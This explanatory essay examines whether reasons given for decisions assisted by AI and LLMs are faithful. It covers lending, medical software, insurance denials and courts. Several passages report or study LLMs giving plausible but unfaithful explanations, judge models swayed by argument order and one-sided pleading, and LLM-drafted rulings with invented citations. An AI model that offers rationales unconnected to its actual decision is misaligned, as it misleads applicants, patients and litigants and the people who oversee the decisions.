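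A company can't meet this duty by sending a complicated formula or describing every step of the computation, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. It also can't use the computation's complexity as an excuse for not explaining it. The Court suggested that in a case like CK's it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For example, the agency might have told her that she would have passed with a different address. This is a counterfactual explanation, and it has the weaknesses described earlier, above all that the company chooses which counterfactual to send. But it would have given CK more to challenge than a remark about equal weights.

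The Court ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant can see. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a trade secret is at risk. This gives applicants an advantage over US law as NCLC describes it, because somebody independent may examine the agency's method. The process also takes time, and CK's dispute had already lasted longer than a phone contract would.

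Producing a credit score automatically is itself an automated decision if a lender or other company draws strongly on the score when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The Court had held this in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), which concerned a German credit agency and a refused loan. The credit agency's scoring could therefore count as an automated decision even if the phone company decided whether to offer the contract.

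The explanation has to describe the procedure actually applied, so a convincing but unfaithful one shouldn't satisfy the Court. If a lender used an LLM to make the decision and then sent applicants the explanation it generated, the lender would need separate evidence that the explanation was true.

### Which European rights apply now

Refused borrowers can still use their rights under Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but Contestability's *Before a refused applicant can contest the grounds, she has to know* (2026), a research note from 21 November, still describes the right of access and the right to information about the logic as open to them. The right to information about the logic has a large gap, because it covers only decisions made by software alone or by someone who draws strongly on a score. A lender can argue that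 it doesn't apply when an officer really weighed an LLM's advice along with other evidence, and an applicant can hardly tell whether the officer did.

Two newer laws cover more of these cases. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 lets applicants ask for a clear explanation and a review of any creditworthiness assessment that involved automated processing. It doesn't cover mortgages. National rules implementing the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026.

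Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation. It applies when someone bases a decision on output from certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, so it can cover a loan officer who follows an LLM's advice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, which could include how the officer assessed the LLM's advice. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

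It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit assessment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant could argue that it has applied since August 2026, the Act's general starting date. A lender could reply that no system counts as high-risk until the rules for classifying systems apply. Until a court decides, a cautious adviser would rely on the GDPR and the consumer credit rules.

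### Who decided, and who holds the file

Applicants can use any of these rights only if they know whom to ask. Two decisions that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, adopted on 7 October 2026 show that they may not know this.

They arose from one complaint by an employee of Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company. She had applied through a portal for a loan sold under Poste's BancoPosta brand, but the lender was Deutsche Bank. She complained that when the bank refused her, it entered her existing debts and net income in a platform it shared with Poste, where her colleagues who handled loan files could see them.

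Contestability reports that the Garante fined Poste €48,000 and the bank €33,000 for failing to name each other in their privacy notices as recipients of her data. Their agreements described each company as processing data on the other's behalf, but the Garante found that each was responsible in its own right.

According to the bank, an applicant learns only the final outcome, from Poste. The analysis of her creditworthiness stays between the two companies. The bank can type a note telling Poste why it refused someone, so that Poste can explain the refusal. An applicant who asked Poste for the reasons would therefore be asking a company that hadn't made the decision and might know only what was in the note.

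The Garante didn't find that software had made the credit decision, and it didn't consider whether the applicant had received adequate reasons or could have obtained the bank's analysis. As Contestability notes, naming both companies would at least tell a refused applicant where to send her request. Poste, or a company like it, could make the confusion worse by using an LLM to turn the bank's short note into a friendly letter. The letter would look like an explanation from the decision-maker, although the LLM would have no information about the decision beyond the note.

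The US Fair Credit Reporting Act deals with part of this problem. If a report from an outside company contributed to a refusal, the lender must identify that company, and the applicant has 60 days to request a free copy of her file from it. PYMNTS points out that her rights over a rental record therefore depend on how the lender obtained it. The notice required by the act needn't give reasons for the refusal, so a rejected tenant, who isn't applying for credit, may learn which company supplied a report but not what in it counted against her. NCLC adds that landlords often fail to send the notice, and that many courts don't let consumers sue over this.

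### LLMs that decide on loans

None of these cases involved an LLM. The Austrian and German disputes concerned credit agencies' scores, and the Wells Fargo procedure is for models that predict default from a fixed set of inputs. Cheng, Wang and Ghose (2026), in *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making*, describe AI as already widely used in loan approval, typically to make a recommendation that a loan officer reviews. They are referring to AI in general, so this doesn't establish how many lenders let an LLM recommend refusals. The model they document in detail is a research model.

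Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to approve or refuse mortgage applications from a public US dataset and to explain each decision. The model writes its reasoning first, then an explanation, then its decision. In the first stage of training, it learned from structured answers by a stronger model. In the second, they rewarded it for correct decisions, and the reward applied to the reasoning and explanation as well as the decision. In the third, they trained a separate set of weights to make explanations for consumers more readable and polite, without changing the weights trained for correct decisions.

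The table shows how well three models predicted application outcomes, measured by F1 score. The score combines the share of a model's positive predictions that were right with the share of actual positives it found, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Explaining to loan officers | Explaining to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B after training | 0.897 | 0.893 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 0.723 | 0.726 |
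| GPT-5 | 0.730 | 0.771 |

The trained model performed almost as well as the best conventional methods, which combine decision trees. Loan professionals thought its explanations focused better on risk than the untrained model's, and consumers found them clearer, fairer and easier to act on.

These are good results for a small model, but "correct" here means matching lenders' past decisions. If those lenders wrongly refused some applicants, the model was rewarded for refusing similar people. In addition, the ratings measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

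Cheng and colleagues' best argument for faithfulness is that the model writes its explanation before its decision, so the explanation can influence the decision. Rewarding the whole text for a correct decision also encourages the model to mention facts associated with correct decisions. But the tests on medical questions showed that writing the explanation first doesn't guarantee faithfulness. A fact that usually accompanies refusals may also have played no part in a particular one. A US lender would still have to test whether the model actually considered the facts in each letter.

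Cheng and colleagues wanted the same decision rule for both audiences. The trained model's scores in the two columns are much closer together than GPT-5's, but they still differ, so the model must have decided at least some applications differently depending on whom it was addressing. A lender that ran it once for the officer and again for the applicant could occasionally refuse a loan and then send the applicant reasons from a run that had approved it. The lender could avoid this by deciding once and rewriting the officer's explanation for the applicant, but someone would then have to check that the rewritten letter still gave the same reasons.

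## Medicine and the courts: who must give reasons when a model contributed

A US lender can let software refuse a loan as long as the lender tells the applicant the real reasons, but doctors and judges are supposed to have reasons of their own. A doctor who recommends an operation should be able to defend it to the patient, and a judge who sends someone to prison has to explain why. If an LLM supplied some of those reasons, the patient or defendant can't tell from the text whether the doctor or judge thought them through and agreed or copied them in a hurry.

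When a model contributes to a decision, the law mainly requires that a person make the final decision, and does much less to ensure that the reasons given are that person's own.

### Software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration, or FDA, regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016, Congress exempted software that meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
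2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It makes recommendations to a health professional but doesn't replace or direct their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The FDA's current guidance on these conditions dates from January 2026 and isn't binding. It recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by explaining in plain language what the software is for, what information it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. The FDA adds that doctors will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the software's logic applied to the patient, for instance which of the patient's results matched which guideline criteria.

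The guidance mentions AI only in passing, and the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the FDA left out. At a public briefing in March, an official said that software that uses an LLM "may meet this criterion" if it sufficiently enables independent review, according to the transcript, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026). The table applies the guidance to five possible uses.

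| What the LLM does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lists treatments for kidney failure from a named guideline and shows which of the patient's results match it | Could be exempt | The doctor can check each step |
| Interprets a CT scan | Device | It analyses an image |
| Warns that a patient may have sepsis | Device | The doctor has too little time to review the basis |
| Advises patients directly | Device | The user isn't a health professional |
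| Recommends a drug for reasons the doctor can't trace to a source | Probably a device | The doctor can't review the basis |

The word "basis" is ambiguous. It could mean the medical case for a recommendation, which an LLM can provide by citing the right guideline and test results. It could also mean whatever produced the recommendation. In that case the doctor would need a faithful explanation, and the tests on medical questions described earlier found that LLMs often don't give one. The FDA's wording fits both readings, because the agency asks for sources that a doctor can evaluate and also for the inputs "used to generate the recommendations". An LLM that copied a diagnosis from a referral letter and then justified it from a textbook would satisfy the first request but not the second.

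The fourth condition also concerns what the developer intends, which may differ from what doctors do. The FDA excludes urgent decisions because people over-rely on automated suggestions, especially when rushed. But in Chanda and colleagues' experiment, wrong answers with seemingly supportive citations often misled physicians even though their task was not urgent. The FDA says some developers may need to test whether users can review the basis for a recommendation, but officials said at the March briefing that they had no specific recommendations on how to do so.

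Exempt software reaches doctors without FDA review. The exemption takes the opposite side from London on whether testing can replace understanding, because it accepts a doctor's ability to check the software's reasons in place of a regulator's check of the evidence. This is reasonable for software that matches patients to a published guideline, but it is a poor arrangement when an LLM gives convincing reasons that had little to do with its recommendation.

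The January guidance extended the exchange to some software that gives a single recommendation. Such software fails the third condition, but the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The doctor then has no list of alternatives to compare, so they have to rely more on the stated basis to judge the recommendation.

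The FDA has not settled how to regulate LLMs that do count as devices, and in August it asked for comments on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the proposal would assess a device by how independently it acts and how serious a mistake would be. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers argue developers should answer for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate them. The providers have a point, but their argument is in some tension with the exemption, which assumes that a doctor can evaluate each recommendation well enough not to depend on it.

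### What patients have to be told

Doctors must generally tell patients about the important risks of a treatment and the alternatives to it. This duty covers the medical reasons for the treatment, whatever their source. It is less clear whether doctors must also mention that an LLM suggested the treatment, and some US states have begun to legislate on this.

Since September 2025, Texas has required doctors who use AI for diagnosis to tell their patients and to review the records the AI creates. When generative AI writes a message about a patient's health, California requires the clinic to label it and explain how to reach a human. This rule doesn't apply if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

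Neither law entitles the patient to know what the model recommended, why, or whether the doctor agreed. A patient who hears "we use AI to help with diagnosis" can ask further questions, but that doesn't tell her whether her doctor reached the diagnosis alone and the AI confirmed it, or the AI suggested it and the doctor saw no reason to object. She would want to know this when deciding whether to get a second opinion, and the doctor could tell her in one sentence.

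The Californian exception is based on the assumption that professionals make a message their own by reviewing it. Whether they do depends on how carefully they read it, and a doctor with fifty messages to approve in a morning may not read any of them very carefully.

### An insurer's forecast and the end of a patient's care

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall and went into a nursing facility. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run form of the US government's health insurance for older people. According to a lawsuit that his estate and other patients' families brought in 2023, his insurer, UnitedHealth, stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family then paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died.

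The lawsuit alleges that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict, instead of doctors, to deny care. UnitedHealth hasn't published how the program works, but it seems to be a statistical model that forecasts how long a patient will need care, not an LLM. UnitedHealth began using it in July 2019, when LLMs were far less capable. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* describes an investigation by the news site STAT, which reported that managers wanted staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If that goal applied to each patient, a 20-day stay could differ from the projection by only about five hours, which would leave most doctors little room for judgement.

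Medicare's standard notice tells such patients when their coverage will end and how to appeal. The insurer has to send its specific reasons only after a patient appeals, so patients must decide whether to appeal before they learn those reasons. The lawsuit also alleges that staff refused to show patients and doctors the nH Predict reports because they were proprietary.

The families claim that more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. If both figures were right, 10,000 denials would lead to about 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would review the other 9,980. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so we can't assume that 90% of the unreviewed denials were wrong too. But even if only a tenth were wrong, about 1,000 people would have lost care they were entitled to.

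Federal Medicare law overrode several of the families' state-law claims. The judge let their contract claims continue because UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, so the legal question is who made them, regardless of how good the reasons were.

This affects what the families can find out. On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions (*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*). The company must also produce records from its AI review board and documents on how it evaluated and paid the staff who made care recommendations. It doesn't have to produce the program's data, rules or source code, or the medical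 guidelines behind it, because the judge wasn't persuaded that these were relevant to a claim for breach of contract. The families could therefore win without learning why the program predicted such a short stay for a particular patient.

The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it adopted the program. The timing suggests that the program caused the rise but doesn't prove it, because the company may have changed other policies too. UnitedHealth denies the central allegation. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the program is a guide for planning care and that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the patient's plan (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The March order leaves that dispute for later.

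The case was still at an early stage in the second half of 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 14 September to submit expert evidence for their request to sue on behalf of all affected patients. In *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026), filed on 17 August, they argued that UnitedHealth was too late to add a defence based on how regulators approve premiums.

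Some states now regulate such decisions directly. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed professional to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary, and software that assists must use the patient's own history, not only group data. Since July 2026, Arizona has required a medical director to review each such denial personally and use independent judgement. State rules like these generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans, so they wouldn't have helped Lokken. Federal officials told those plans in 2024 that an algorithm may help predict how long a patient will need care, but a prediction alone can't justify ending that care.

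A doctor can satisfy all these rules on paper by signing what the software recommends. An insurer could also have an LLM write a detailed clinical justification for each denial, which would make a rushed signature look like careful judgement. Regulators would learn more from how long doctors spend on each case and how often they disagree with the software than from the denial letters.

### A risk score that a defendant couldn't inspect

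Courts faced a version of this problem before LLMs, in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Wisconsin prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, including trying to flee a traffic officer. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a defendant's criminal record and interview answers. The judge mentioned Loomis's high-risk rating when sentencing him to six years in prison.

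Loomis could see his scores and check most of the facts behind them, but he couldn't find out how COMPAS weighed those facts because its maker treated the method as a trade secret. He argued that this violated his right to due process, since he couldn't challenge the scores' scientific validity. He also objected that the scores described groups of offenders rather than him, and that the program took gender into account.

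The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that Loomis had been able to check the information about himself, and that the judge had other grounds and would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS score. But it barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and required them to state other factors that independently support the sentence. Reports containing COMPAS scores must also warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores rest on group data, that nobody had yet validated the program for Wisconsin's population, and that some studies suggest the program may rate minority offenders as riskier than they are.

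Critics thought a warning was not enough. The *Harvard Law Review* objected in 2017 that judges can't learn from a warning how much to discount a score, and can't work it out themselves if they can't examine the program. Reading "high risk" may also change how a judge sees the rest of the file.

A judge can also meet the requirement to give independent reasons without revealing how the score changed the sentence. Suppose a judge would have given four years, but reads the score and gives six, citing the seriousness of the crime and the defendant's record. Those reasons would be true, and they might support six years as well as four. The only way to see the score's effect would be to compare the final sentence with the one the judge had in mind before reading the score, and *Loomis* doesn't require judges to record that earlier sentence.

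### Judges who use LLMs

An LLM can write a judge's reasons, whereas COMPAS produced a score that the judge could mention or ignore. Judges have already signed LLM-written reasons that were false.

In July 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misreported outcomes. The same month, Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, replaced an order that named people who weren't parties to the case and misquoted the state law in dispute. In letters that a US senator published in October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before their usual checks.

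One of the parties can also give a judge false reasons. In June 2025, a Georgia appeals court threw out a divorce ruling that relied on two nonexistent cases. The husband's lawyer appeared to have drafted the ruling, and the trial judge had signed it.

People found these errors because anyone can look up a case or compare a quotation with its source. A fluent but weak legal argument is harder to spot. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), LLMs took the qualifying exam for Poland's appeal chamber for public contracts, which includes drafting a judgment. Experienced members of the chamber said one model's work "looks legitimate until you read it carefully". The models averaged 72% for factual correctness but less than 40% for legal reasoning. Current models would probably do much better, but that would make their remaining mistakes harder to notice.

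Some courts have used LLMs more carefully. Christopher McNall, an English tax judge, disclosed in a 2025 decision that he had used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise the parties' documents, and said that the judgment and reasoning were his own. Metikoš and van Domselaar report that the Rotterdam court in the Netherlands has tried an LLM that helps judges write verdicts in criminal cases.

Official guidance puts the responsibility on the judge. Interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, allows judges and staff to use AI but warns them not to delegate core judicial functions to it and tells them to verify its output. The guidance for England and Wales, updated in October 2025, makes judges personally responsible for everything issued in their name and advises against using AI for legal research or analysis. It doesn't generally require them to disclose how they prepared a judgment.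 PILA's *Irish Study Finds AI Legal Decision-Makers Can Be "Talked Into" Verdicts* reports that Irish judges are also preparing guidance, for lawyers and litigants.

A litigant in London may never learn that an LLM helped to write the judgment against them. The European Convention on Human Rights gives litigants the right to a reasoned judgment and to see the material before the court. These rights might cover an LLM's draft, but Metikoš and van Domselaar found no case that settles the question. The GDPR's right to an explanation is unlikely to help, because courts mostly use AI to assist judges rather than replace them.

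### Whether the judgment still records the judge's reasons

Judges have long signed text that someone else, usually a law clerk, drafted. If the judge tells the clerk the result and the main grounds, and then corrects the draft, the judgment records the judge's reasons in the clerk's words. An LLM can do the same drafting from the same instructions, and the litigant seems to lose nothing.

But if the judge gives the LLM only the result, the model has to find grounds for it, and may find better ones than the judge had. A judge who disbelieved a witness because of his manner might sign three paragraphs the model wrote about inconsistencies in his statements. The paragraphs could all be accurate, and the judge might sincerely agree after reading them, but the inconsistencies wouldn't be why the judge disbelieved the witness.

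Writing an opinion also tests the decision. Judges sometimes say that an opinion "won't write", meaning that they changed their minds about a conclusion when they couldn't justify it on paper. An LLM can write a respectable opinion for either side of most disputes, so a judge who leaves the drafting to it may not notice that a conclusion is hard to justify.

A model's contribution to a judge's reasons matters more when an appeal court relies on the judge's assessment than when it can check the argument itself. Appeal courts decide pure questions of law for themselves, so it makes little difference who thought of the argument. But on whether a witness was honest or how long a sentence should be, they usually defer to the trial judge, who heard and weighed the evidence. That deference is unjustified if the weighing in the judgment is a plausible reconstruction by a model that did not observe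 the witness's testimony. Similarly, a doctor reading a colleague's notes can check an LLM's argument from the test results, but has to trust the note about how the patient looked.

As a simple safeguard, judges could record their decision and main grounds before they read an LLM's draft, much as Xu and colleagues recommend that doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. If the final judgment gave different grounds, the judge would at least notice and have to decide whether they had changed their mind. This would take a few minutes per case, but it wouldn't help where the LLM had already summarised the evidence, because the judge's first impression would then depend on what the summary left out.

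### How far better advocacy sways a model

If a judge asks an LLM who should win a case, it gives legal reasons with its answer. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how much an LLM's choice of winner depends on who argued the case. They chose 15 hard appeals with no agreed right answer, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The judges had disagreed on all of them.

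Four LLMs acted as advocates and argued each side in up to 300 words, producing 1,200 arguments in total. In each trial, a model acting as judge received the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, always from different advocates. The judge had to reason step by step and name the winner on the last line. Suttle and Lillis tested 20 versions of the judge, using different models and settings, in about 24,000 trials.

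They measured how persuadable a judge was with the formula

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n,

where m₁ and m₂ are the number of times each of two advocates won and n is the number of trials between them. Each advocate argued both sides of the cases at random, so if only the facts and the law mattered, each should win about half the time and p should be close to 0. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p is (75 − 25)/200 = 0.25. If it wins all of them, p is 0.5.

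Every judge was persuadable. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and about 70% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The table shows four of the judges.

| Judge | Stronger advocate won, on average | Strongest advocate beat the weakest | Winner changed when the order of the parties was reversed | Changed its own view after hearing only the other side |
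|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The last two columns suggest that GPT-5-nano could hardly distinguish a good argument from a bad one, although it looks like the most independent judge in the first two. It changed its verdict in most trials when given only one side's argument, and reversing the order of the parties changed the winner more than half the time. A court that tested only whether better advocates won more often might choose the worst judge of the four.

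Some of the changes in the third column are random. Without any arguments, GPT-5.1 gave its most common answer 93% of the time, so two identical runs could disagree in up to about 13% of cases, not far below the 17% in the column. For Claude, the same calculation gives about 6%, compared with 18% in the column, so the order seems to have made a difference.

A judge should be open to persuasion, because a hearing is pointless if a good argument can't change the judge's mind. Suttle and Lillis don't claim to know how persuadable a judge should be, and they didn't test human judges, who may be swayed just as much by good lawyers. The models they tested are now about a year old, and the larger ones resisted one-sided arguments better than the small ones.

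But if the stronger advocate won by raising a legal point that the other had missed, the judge had a proper reason to prefer it. Suttle and Lillis found some evidence of this. When an advocate that had seen the arguments from the real case faced the same model without them, the informed version won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. Two law graduates also compared pairs of arguments. Both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the models did, but neither rated GPT-4o's lowest, although the models consistently found them the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their judgments are an unreliable standard. Still, the models may have been responding to something that lawyers wouldn't count as a strength.

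The study gives grounds for doubting that the judges' written reasons were faithful, though it didn't test this. Suppose a model finds for the tenant and cites the lease and the statute, but would have found for the landlord on the same lease and statute if the landlord's argument had come first. The cited reasons then can't fully explain the decision, and no judgment would list the order of the arguments among its grounds. Suttle and Lillis also noticed that the winner a model named on its last line occasionally contradicted the reasoning above it, so in those cases the reasons don't explain the result. They don't say how often this happened.

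A judge who consults an LLM on a hard question should therefore treat its reasons as a capable lawyer's arguments, to accept or reject on their merits, and not as a record of why the model chose that side. The judge could also run the case several times with the parties in both orders. If the winner changes, the model's choice deserves little weight, although its arguments for each side may still be useful. If the same party always wins, that is better evidence that the law decided the outcome, but not proof, since that party could have won because it had the better lawyer.

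Suttle and Lillis worry most about that last possibility where one side can't afford good representation. Their results suggest that a tenant who writes her own argument could lose to a landlord whose lawyer or newer LLM wrote a better one. PILA reports that Suttle and Lillis want courts to measure and disclose how persuadable a system is before using it. Disclosure would give the tenant something to raise on appeal, but she would need an adviser to do so.
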